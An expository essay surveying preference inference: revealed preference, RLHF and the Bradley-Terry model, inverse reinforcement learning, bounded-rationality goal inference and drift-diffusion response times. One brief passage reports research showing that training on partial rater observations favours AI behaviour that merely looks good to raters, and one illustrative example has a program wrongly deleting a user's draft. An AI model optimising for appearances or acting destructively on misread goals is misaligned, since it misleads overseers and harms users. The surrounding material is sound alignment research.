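# Inferring and extrapolating human preferences from deliberation

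## Why choices are incomplete evidence of what people want

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from evidence about them, mainly their choices. Economists infer preferences to forecast demand and judge policies, and AI developers do it to give their systems goals that people would endorse. A *preference* is a person's ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective, because they belong to a particular person or group, and comparative, because they rank one thing against another. A choice is an action, and people choose actions based on the outcomes they expect. If the expectation is false, the choice can go against the preference.

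In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a man called Fred who faces two boxes, A and B, only one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. If Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along, even though he chose box A.

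Now take an onlooker who sees only the request. It fits the true story, in which Fred wants a diamond and has a false belief about where it is. It fits equally well a story in which Fred wants an empty box and believes, correctly, that box A is empty. A little algebra shows why. Let p be the probability Fred gives to the diamond's being in box A, and let u(diamond) and u(empty) be numbers for how much he wants each outcome. By his own lights Fred does better with box A exactly when

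(2p − 1) × (u(diamond) − u(empty)) > 0.

A product is positive when both factors are positive or both are negative. So the onlooker can infer from the request that Fred's belief and his desire have the same sign, but not which sign. Watching Fred ask again tomorrow does not help if his belief stays the same.

The request is consistent with the second story, which we reject only because of our general knowledge about people and diamonds.

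### Revealed preference

A *revealed preference* is a ranking inferred from observed choices, assuming that people choose what they prefer. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the idea in 1938 to free economics from the concept of utility, which nobody knew how to measure. Under the simplest version of the rule, X ranks at least as high as Y if the person picks X when Y is also available. Later economists showed how to turn a finite list of consistent choices into a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options.

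Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, points out that the standard theory of consumer choice can leave out beliefs because it assumes that shoppers already have all the relevant information. When they don't, inferring preferences from choices alone can give the wrong answer. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, believing it is avocado cream. Someone who looked only at the choice would wrongly conclude that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful and would want it again.

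Even accurate beliefs can make choices misleading evidence of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a guest who stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but goes home when the host offers tea or cocaine. These choices seem to rank tea above home and then home above tea, but they are consistent because the guest learned from the new offer what sort of evening it would be.

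Some economists and philosophers accept all this and keep the theory anyway. They hold that a preference, as economics uses the word, is just a pattern in choices, and that economists often do well to leave the pattern's causes unexamined, because their results then hold whatever psychologists discover. Beck replies that applying a pattern to new situations depends on getting people's beliefs right, and the theory provides no way to do that. This seems correct, but anyone who wants to help Fred can reply more simply that the pattern, "Fred asks for box A", is what needed interpreting in the first place.

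*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) proposes using some of a person's choices to infer what they believe, and then using those beliefs to interpret their other choices. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads six times, and a woman bets on tails next even though the bet on heads offers better terms. If she values a dollar equally however the coin lands, her bet reveals a false belief that tails is now more likely. If after six heads she also chooses to receive blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, an observer can infer that she prefers blueberries, because she assigned them to the outcome she thinks is more likely.

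The same method works on Fred. Offer him a dollar for correctly naming the box with the diamond. If he names box A, then p is above one half and the first factor in the product is positive. The second must be positive too, so he wants the diamond. But the inference assumes that Fred's liking for dollars has nothing to do with where the diamond is, and the bet does not establish that. Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge that some such assumption is always present. Their extreme case is a person who takes cake over painful death whenever she has the choice, but who would be happiest if someone imposed painful death on her without asking. No choice of hers could refute this hypothesis, because it concerns how she would feel when she has no choice. The hypothesis is absurd, but an observer has to reject it on grounds other than her choices. There is also a general proof that choices alone, in any number,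 do not determine preferences.

### How AI systems learn from pairwise choices

Machine-learning researchers face this problem in practice because they often train a system by *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. This requires a *reward function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. Nobody knows how to write one down for a task such as scrambling an egg.

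*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes learning the reward function from comparisons instead. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a program playing an Atari game. They marked the better clip, called a tie, or declined to compare, taking three to five seconds on average. One program fitted a reward function to these answers while another learned to behave in ways that scored well on it. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

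Developers of language models adopted the method, using pairs of written answers instead of video clips. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe around the launch of ChatGPT. Developers first trained the model on roughly ten thousand example answers, then fitted a reward function to people's comparisons of its answers (33,000 prompts in the original work), and finally trained the model to score well on that function. Recipes now have more steps, and much of the newer training rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Developers still use comparisons, however. The last stage of the published recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 mixes checkable problems with reward functions fitted to preferences.

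The usual link between a reward function and a person's choices is the *Bradley-Terry model*, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If u(x) is the number that the reward function gives to x, the probability that the person picks x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

When the two options' numbers are equal, the person picks each option half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better option a 73 per cent chance of being picked, a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99 per cent. In chess ratings, a difference in points likewise corresponds to a chance of winning. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to every number doesn't change the predictions. Fitting the model means finding the numbers that make the observed choices most probable.

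So the model allows for mistakes, but only random slips, which are common when two options are nearly tied and rare when one is far better. It assumes that people are always more likely to choose the better option. If people err this way, collecting more comparisons averages the errors away.

Fred's error is different because more data doesn't correct it. Suppose a hundred people share his wrong guess, and ninety of them ask for box A, which is empty. The fitted gap between box A and box B is then the logarithm of 90/10, or about 2.2 in favour of box A. If a thousand such people answered in the same proportion, the estimate would still be 2.2, but with less uncertainty. The formula has no term for a false belief, so the belief's effect is included in u and can't be distinguished from a preference. Christiano and colleagues added a correction for careless answers, a 10 per cent chance that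 the person responds at random, which caps every prediction at 95 per cent. It would not help here, because random answers favour neither box.

Researchers often use a more general version called *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the chance of a choice rises exponentially with its expected utility. A parameter sets how reliably the person chooses the best option, from pure chance to perfect choice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people also depart from the best choice in systematic ways, such as responding to how a question is framed, weighing losses more heavily than gains, and anchoring on the first number they hear. The model can account for false beliefs, but only if the modeller calculates expected utility from the person's own beliefs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses what happens when the modeller doesn't do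 this. When human raters see only part of what an AI system did, they choose by what they believe happened, but the standard algorithm treats their choices as judgments of what did happen. Even with unlimited comparisons, training then favours behaviour that looks good given what the raters can see.

Some experimental evidence suggests that raters' beliefs affect their comparisons. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. Both clips showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had watched nothing. Those who saw the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people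 in each group).

The effect was small, and the group that watched nothing did not differ significantly from either of the others. The researchers also excluded more than 40 per cent of their participants in quality checks and analysed only answers given with extreme confidence. The crash video might have made people warier of fast driving in general rather than changing what they believed about this car, although the crash group did write less favourably about the car's abilities. I would not rely on the size of the effect, but its direction is what we would expect from Fred's case.

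The Bradley-Terry model also makes simplifications unrelated to error. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it assumes, among other things, that preferences lie on a single scale and that it doesn't matter who is answering. Both assumptions can fail. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different attribute decides each comparison. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, presents the model as a local approximation and warns that raters' fatigue, expertise and instructions all affect the data. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds time pressure to this list and notes that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

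### Evidence from deliberation

If a choice doesn't show what someone wants, what came before it might. *Deliberation* is what a person or group does between facing a question and settling it: planning, weighing reasons, gathering facts, talking it over. *Process data* are records of deliberation, such as response times, changes of plan and spoken reasoning, rather than of its outcome. If the onlooker had heard Fred mutter that the heavier box must have the diamond in it, and seen him weigh both boxes in his hands, it would have been even harder to believe that he wanted an empty box.

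Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention. A decision made after long thought is then stronger evidence of preference than one made in a hurry. This is plausible, and it implies that comparisons made in three to five seconds are weaker evidence than slower ones. But more thought can't correct errors that come from missing facts. Fred could think for a week without opening a box and still guess wrong.

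*Extrapolation* means estimating what a person would want under stated better conditions, such as more time or more information. The preferences she would have under those conditions are her *idealised preferences*, a notion philosophers of welfare have long used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard Arneson's definition of them as the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The main difficulty, it notes, is that there seems to be no easy way to find out what those preferences are.

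It helps to distinguish three questions: what a person's deliberation shows about her present preferences, what she would want with more time or better information, and what humanity as a whole would want under such conditions. Records of her thinking bear directly on her present preferences. A claim about what she would want is a prediction, and in modest cases a researcher can test it by giving her the time or information and asking again. Nobody can run that test on humanity, whose members may also continue to disagree. Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition addresses the third question by having an AI act on the wishes on which humanity's extrapolated volitions agree.

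### Finding a preference and forming one

Deliberation does not always uncover a preference that was already there. Fred wanted the diamond before he learned where it was, and learning this changed only which box he would ask for. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no ranking of the two when she starts to think, and if she has one when she finishes, the thinking may have produced it.

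The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's ranking of options. Some gaps can close in only one way, and typically exist because the person has not yet reflected or lacks some knowledge. Others could close in several ways, and nothing about the person settles which. The rest cannot close at all. Robert Nozick thought that deciding often involves gaps of the second kind, and that a person who decides is giving her reasons weights they did not already have. Some psychologists go further and hold that people construct many preferences when asked for them, influenced by how the question is put. If so, a rater's comparison of two answers may record a preference that the rater formed only when asked to compare them.

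The value of a deliberation's results depends on whether deliberation reveals existing preferences or forms new ones. If it reveals them, two careful deliberations by the same person should reach the same conclusion, and when they don't, at least one has gone wrong. If it forms them, the two may reach different conclusions without either being mistaken, and "what she would want after reflection" has no single answer until someone specifies the kind of reflection. Even if the two agreed, that would not show that the preferences already existed, because the same briefing can influence a person the same way twice.

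Yudkowsky also considers a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. He asks what, according to Fred's volition, the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and Yudkowsky grants that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs. A helper who corrects Fred's belief about the boxes leaves his wishes unchanged, but one who plans those years of education influences what he ends up wanting.

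## Inferring goals from how far a person planned

People usually plan how to get what they want, but they often plan badly. They stop thinking too soon, act on false beliefs, or give in to temptation. An observer who knew how a person's planning goes wrong could infer that person's goal even from a failed attempt. Computer scientists call the general task of inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. Methods from around 2000 assumed that people act optimally. Later methods mostly assumed Boltzmann rationality, which allows only for random mistakes.

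### One policy, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that, without assumptions about how a person plans, behaviour alone is not enough to infer both their planning and their reward function. A *policy* specifies what a person would do in every situation. A *planner* is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The proof assumes the observer knows the whole policy, so watching the person longer would add nothing. The observer only has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce that policy.

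Suppose a man cycles to work on dry days, takes the bus on wet ones, and makes no other decisions. At least three explanations fit his choices.

| Explanation | Dry, cycle | Dry, bus | Wet, cycle | Wet, bus | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the action with the highest number |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the action with the lowest number |
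| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cycles when dry and takes the bus when wet, whatever the numbers |

Each row predicts every journey correctly, so observing ten more years of commuting would not show which one is right. But the right way to help the man depends on which row is true. A helper who accepted R would buy him bicycle lights. A helper who accepted −R would think he chooses wrongly every day, and would push him onto the bus in sunshine. A helper who accepted the indifferent explanation would have no reason to help him at all.

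Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and returns the observed policy, so every reward function is compatible with everything the person does. Fred's request for box A didn't show whether he wanted the diamond, because nobody had established what he believed. Here, the observer can know all the facts of the situation and still be unable to infer the man's goal, because nobody has established how he plans.

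Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem showing that, whatever an AI does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall any course of action could have. A person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, so the AI can't rule out this one, and in principle it could do very badly.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

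Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

A program that describes both a planner and a reward function can produce the policy by running one on the other, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. If that program takes a million characters, the indifferent explanation takes the same million plus a line setting every reward to zero, which puts it very near the minimum. The rational explanation in the table is also short. It gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy prescribes and 0 to everything else, then picks the action with the highest reward. Applied to a real person, it implies that she has never made a mistake. The anti-rational explanation is only two minus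 signs longer.

Simplicity also does little to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. The correct explanation of her behavior combines her reward function with a planner that accurately describes all her biases. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and have the planner reverse it back before doing anything else, the new explanation fits equally well and is only a few characters longer.

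These results hold for any programming language in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the single character 0, but they would have to know that explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make the method work either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the correct explanation is longer than the silly ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the silly ones. They call this a conjecture and argue for it without proving it. Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to state how large each bias is in each circumstance. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy records what people would pay, but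 not how much of that price was a mistake. The conjecture seems likely to be true, but even if it's false, a tie between R and −R is bad enough.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

Two years before this proof, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) took a more modest approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They wrote down particular ways people go wrong and used a program to work out which best explained a given case.

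In the main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut store, and she ends up eating at the donut store. Her path makes little sense whichever place she prefers, because she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same store if she wanted donuts, and she should have kept walking if she wanted the café.

*Hyperbolic discounting* explains why Alice sets out for the café but stops for donuts. In this model, a person divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per minute and, with no delay, the donuts are worth 6 to Alice and the café is worth 12. At the start, the donut store is three minutes away and the café is five. The donuts are then worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the café 12/6 = 2, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the donut store, the donuts are worth 6 and the café,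 still two minutes away, is worth only 12/3 = 4, so she goes in.

Economists would call Alice *naive* because she didn't foresee this. A second walker, Beth, has the same tastes but is *sophisticated* and knows what would happen at the door. If a six-minute detour reaches the café without passing the store, Beth takes it, because she values it at 12/7, or about 1.7, and expects only 1.5 from the direct route.

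The program runs this reasoning backwards. Each candidate explanation specifies how much the walker likes each restaurant, what she believes about which are open, how impatient she is, whether she foresees her own temptation, and how random her actions are. Bayes' rule then gives

P(explanation | path) ∝ P(path | explanation) × P(explanation).

The program concludes from Alice's path that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she stopped at the donut store. If a noodle shop along Beth's path turns out to be closed, another possible explanation for her path is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

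The most interesting test used three walks by one person, who ate donuts twice and reached the café once, by the detour. Counting her choices suggests that she prefers donuts, but the program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because two lapses and one deliberate detour fit someone who prefers the café but is tempted by donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. This is weak support, because an even split is within the 7-point margin of error.

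Other results were clearer. In a group of 120 people who had already seen the walker go to the café twice, temptation was the most popular explanation for both the lapse and the detour. People without that background more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference, and the program's three highest-scoring explanations matched those of this second group. But in all these tests, Evans and colleagues compared the program with onlookers' guesses. The walkers were drawings, so they had no real preferences to check against, and the researchers listed finding a better standard as a priority.

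### Goals behind failed plans

Alice had a sound plan but lacked the resolve to follow it. Plans also fail because people don't think far enough ahead. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied this in a maze containing three coloured gems behind locked doors. Each key can be used only once. In one recording, a player who wants the blue gem uses a key on the nearest door and gets stuck, because reaching the gem required collecting two other keys first.

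To interpret such a recording, the program simulates someone who searches ahead until a budget runs out, carries out the best partial plan found so far, and plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The budget varies at random around middling values, on the assumption that very short plans are useless and very long ones take too much effort. The program keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the player's moves have reached its end, and drops guesses that predicted the wrong moves.

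Modelling how far a player planned helps when the player turns back, which Boltzmann rationality treats as just another random slip. In one recording, the player picked up a key, went some way, and then returned for a second key needed only to reach the blue gem. The Boltzmann program still gave the yellow gem the highest probability, while human observers and the new program switched to blue. Across ten recordings, the new program's probabilities correlated with the average guesses of eight people at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann program.

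Three quarters of the way through the maze recordings, the new program ranked the true gem first in 74 per cent of cases. The standard Boltzmann program did so in 33 per cent, no better than guessing among the three gems, largely because its calculations had not converged. A version that received the recordings in advance, which no real observer could have, reached 80 per cent. But one quarter of the way through, that version was right only 44 per cent of the time, while the new program was already at 74 per cent. Much of the gain therefore comes from recognising the goal early, when help is still useful.

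Most of the imperfect recordings came from the same kind of simulated planner that the program assumes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the program on 30 recordings from each of five real people, and it ranked the right gem first in 79 per cent of cases. In a game of stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words, the figure was 73 per cent. These results are encouraging because the program had no information about the people, although it was given a short list of goals that included the one each person was pursuing.

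### Latent inference budgets

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the distribution of planning budgets in advance. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) instead estimated it from behaviour, separately for each person or group. Their *latent inference budget* is the unobserved amount of computation a person puts into a decision.

The method requires an *anytime algorithm*, meaning a procedure that someone can stop after any step and still get a usable answer. Each step builds on the last at a fixed cost. Looking one more move ahead in a maze has this form. If b is the number of steps and R the reward function, the predicted probability of action a in situation s is a sum over all the budgets the person might have used:

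P(a | s) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, R, b).

At a hypothetical fork, the left path leads to a nearby exit and the right path to a better one far away. A person who looks two steps ahead goes right 10 per cent of the time, and one who looks twenty steps ahead goes right 90 per cent of the time. If someone plans shallowly on 70 per cent of occasions and deeply on the rest, she goes right with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. When she goes right, the chance that she planned deeply rises from 30 per cent to 0.27/0.34, or 79 per cent. Going left is weak evidence of which exit she prefers, since she probably never considered the far one.

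A Boltzmann model can't make that allowance, because it takes no account of how hard the better option was to find.

To sum over budgets, the program has to simulate the person at every level of effort. Because of the anytime property, a simulation of twenty steps also produces the answers for one to nineteen steps, so the whole sum takes about as much computation as its last term. The program then looks for the reward function and the distribution of budgets that make the observed actions most probable.

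Jacob and colleagues ran three experiments. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions of the next move in the maze and in chess, and of the colour a speaker meant in the language game.

| Experiment | No search | Fixed budget | Rival with another fitted parameter | Latent budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 | 16 | 20 | 44 |
| Language, grouped by players' skill | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
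| Language, grouped by difficulty | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | 42.06 | 43.64 | 43.77 | 44.17 |
| Chess, grouped by opponent's rating | 42.06 | 43.64 | 43.84 | 44.17 |
| Chess, grouped by time allowed | 42.06 | 43.64 | 43.61 | 44.15 |

In the maze, five simulated walkers with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps headed for exits that carried different rewards. The program recovered their budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model detected no difference between the walkers. But the walkers followed exactly the procedure the program assumes, so this shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true. Even then, it mispredicted more than half of the moves. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the estimated rewards, which are what preference inference is meant to recover.

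The language experiment used 46,994 rounds of a game between real people, in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker calls a purple patch purple, but one who thinks about the listener may call it blue if another patch is more purple. The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning. The program inferred that the weakest pairs of players were purely literal and that stronger pairs were sometimes not, which makes sense. But inferring the budget hardly helped the program work out what speakers meant. It scored 0.1 points higher than the rival in one grouping and 0.8 points lower in the other, where it also did worse than a model with no reasoning.

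For chess, the researchers trained a network on about six million human moves and then fitted latent budgets to 75,000 more. The rival method adjusted how heavily the search relies on the moves that people typically play. Latent budgets did better in every comparison, by about half a point or less. The inferred amount of search also rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, which is good evidence that behaviour can reveal how far people plan. But everyone in the data wanted to win, and the program did not have to infer that goal, so the chess result provides no evidence that knowing how far people plan reveals what they want.

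### What the methods assume

None of these methods refutes the impossibility proof, because each rules out the anti-rational and the indifferent commuter by assumption, before any data are seen. Evans and colleagues consider only walkers who tend towards what they like. The simulated player in the gem maze searches towards a gem. In the latent-budget model, more thinking brings a person's choices closer to the best ones under the reward function. These assumptions are easy to accept, but each method also assumes a particular form of planning, and a mistake there can cause serious errors in the inferred goals.

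*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks. She misses the deadline because she underestimated the work, as people commonly do. A program that accounted only for impatience might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and might delete her draft so that she can do it again.

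Assuming the wrong form of planning can make it impossible to infer a person's true goals, however much data is available. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, imagine a captain who values port A at 10, port B at 5, port C at 1 and shark-infested water at −100. The safe passage to A is narrow. The captain is tired, knows that tired people make steering errors, and sails for B because the route has more room. A standard method lists every reward function for which the observed route is optimal. The captain's true reward function isn't on the list, because a captain who never made steering errors would have gone to A. Çelikok and colleagues prove that a different list, which takes mental effort into account, contains all the reward functions that would explain the route. This list still doesn't show which reward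 function is the captain's, and drawing it up requires knowing what sort of limit the captain was under.

Narrower questions need weaker assumptions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) covers yes-or-no decisions in which the only unknown is how someone weighs one kind of mistake against the other. For example, a juror who convicts whenever she is more than 90 per cent sure of guilt must regard convicting an innocent person as nine times worse than freeing a guilty one, because at her threshold a 10 per cent risk of the first balances a 90 per cent risk of the second. Only doubtful cases can reveal this threshold, since any juror convicts on overwhelming evidence. The paper proves that uncertain decisions make the trade-off easier to identify, and that under stated conditions they identify it exactly, even for people who decide imperfectly.

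Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time Problems*, test rationality instead of assuming it. They consider someone who gathers evidence at a cost and must decide when to stop, in several settings where mistakes cost different amounts. She passes the test if there are costs under which her strategy in each setting does at least as well as her strategies from the other settings would have done there. If no such costs exist, she isn't stopping optimally; otherwise, the method returns all the costs that fit. Passing is only a sign of consistency, which the cyclist's anti-rational double would also show.

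### Learning the biases from data

Because people have so many biases, Shah and colleagues had a neural network learn the planner. They knew from the impossibility proof that this required extra assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then tried adding one of two further assumptions, either that the program is given what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. To apply the second, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

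The people were again simulated. The twelve included naive, sophisticated, short-sighted and overconfident ones, and half also made random slips. They moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The score was the share of the possible reward that an ideal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards.

On average, assuming that everyone was optimal scored 67 per cent, and assuming Boltzmann rationality scored 80. Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards scored 90, and starting from a near-optimal planner scored 85 or 86, depending on the training procedure. When the researchers removed the near-optimal start and let the network learn the planner and rewards freely, the score fell to 3 per cent with one training procedure and −4 with another. This illustrates the impossibility proof, because the network still predicted people's actions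 about as well as before even though the rewards it found were worthless.

Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about their success because a learned planner is only approximate. With an optimal person, an exact planner scored 98 per cent and the learned ones about 87. In the full results, the exact planner did better than the learned ones for all six people who made no random slips, but it scored 9 per cent for two of those who did, which lowered its average to 72. The networks used a 2016 design, so learned planning may well lose less accuracy now, but the method would still need the extra assumption even with better networks.

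### Borrowing people's judgments of one another

Armstrong and Mindermann had already suggested that such assumptions might come from the ones people use to understand each other. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. The proof applies to human observers as much as to programs, so people must share some assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly sensible action that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a small set, together with enough data, would let a program infer the rest.

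On this view, using onlookers as the standard for the donut walks seems less makeshift. If most people explain Alice's lunch by temptation, that is evidence that they share an assumption, which a program could adopt. But the same paper documents that people's judgments vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Participants in a study of a gambling puzzle disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A program that relies on people's judgments therefore needs a rule for whose judgments to use and when to collect them. Even if people agree, they could all misread someone in the same way, and the proof implies that the person's behaviour alone would never expose the error.

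Examining the reasoning behind a decision might help us infer a person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a woman playing poker against Bob. Her full house loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting as though he does. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that she will lose. Either goal would explain the call, but anyone who could inspect her reasoning could tell which one she had.

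That is the best argument for using process data, because the proof concerns only what people do, and a record of how they decided contains more information. But the record also needs interpreting. An observer has to know that a step that looks like an estimate from the cards really is one, and brain activity doesn't come labeled that way. In practice, a friend would find out what the woman wants by watching her play on a night when she already knew Bob's hand, and wouldn't notice that this relies on normative assumptions.

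## Inferring strength of preference from the time taken to choose

The time a person takes to choose is the easiest record of deliberation to collect. A website can time every answer without asking people to do anything extra. People usually answer quickly when they like one option much more than the other and slowly when the two are close, so the time may show how strong a preference is, which a single choice does not. Strength matters whenever outcomes are uncertain. For example, someone who strongly prefers a beach holiday to a week at home might reasonably risk more to get it than someone who only slightly prefers it.

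However, a person may answer slowly either because she is thinking carefully or because she hardly cares which option she gets. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view, careful thought makes the choice better evidence of preference. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need a model of how people reach a decision.

### The drift-diffusion model

In a *drift-diffusion model*, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, so the model predicts both the choice and how long it takes. It is the standard model of this kind in psychology and neuroscience.

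Suppose Maya has to choose between snack x and snack y. She first reads the labels, and modellers call the time this takes *non-decision time*. Then she starts comparing the snacks, and a running total of evidence starts at zero. The total rises by an average of v per second, where v, the *drift*, is the utility of x minus the utility of y. Random noise with a variance of 1 per second also pushes the total up and down. She takes x if the total reaches the *threshold* a first, and y if it reaches −a first. Maya gets no new facts while she compares, so the evidence presumably comes from memory and imagination, such as how each snack tasted last time.

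Two short arguments give the model's predictions. Code a choice of x as +1 and a choice of y as −1. When Maya stops, the total is a times her choice, so on average it is a times her mean choice. The total also grows by v per second, so on average it is v times her mean decision time. These two averages must be equal:

a × mean choice = v × mean time.

The second argument gives the probability p that she picks x. The quantity exp(−2v × total) stays the same on average, because the noise raises its average exactly as fast as the drift lowers it. It starts at 1, so its average when she stops is also 1:

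p × exp(−2av) + (1 − p) × exp(2av) = 1.

Solving for p gives

P(choose x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)).

The mean choice is 2p − 1, which equals tanh(av), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. From the first equation, the mean time is (a/v) × tanh(av), or a² if v is zero. The formula for p is the Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 2av between the options, so ignoring the times leaves only that model.

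With a threshold of 1, the predictions are as follows.

| Drift v | Chance of choosing x | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart from choices alone. A person with v = 2 picks the worse snack about once in 56 choices and a person with v = 3 about once in 400, so an observer would need hundreds of choices to distinguish them. But their mean times differ by almost a third. Dividing mean choice by mean time gives v/a, which is 0.964/0.482 = 2 for the first person and 0.995/0.332 = 3 for the second.

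The threshold a represents caution. Suppose Maya has v = 2 and a = 1, while Ravi has v = 1 and a = 2. Both pick x 98.2 per cent of the time, because choices depend only on the product of v and a. But Ravi takes 1.93 seconds on average and Maya takes 0.48. An observer can't separate preference from caution using one slow answer from a stranger, but can do so with many answers from each person. The choices give av, the ratio of mean choice to mean time gives v/a, and multiplying the two gives v².

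The model also measures v in units of the noise. If Ravi's evidence were noisier than Maya's, his v would be lower even if he wanted the snack just as much. Comparing strengths of preference between people therefore requires a further assumption.

Speed is an even weaker guide to the kind of thinking behind a choice. Krajbich and colleagues warned in 2015 that inferring a type of thinking from speed alone is unsafe. In the model, a single process produces quick answers when v is large and slow ones when it is small. People in an experiment might therefore share money faster than they keep it because generosity is intuitive and selfishness takes thought, or because the sums on offer made sharing the clearly better option for most of them. Different sums could reverse the pattern without any change in how people think.

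### What times add when the noise is unknown

The drift-diffusion model assumes a particular kind of noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) examines what response times can establish when the form of the noise is unknown. It treats a person's utilities as varying between occasions and defines her preference as the ranking of options by average utility. It starts from the known result that, without assumptions about the noise, one cannot infer from how often she picks x and y which she prefers.

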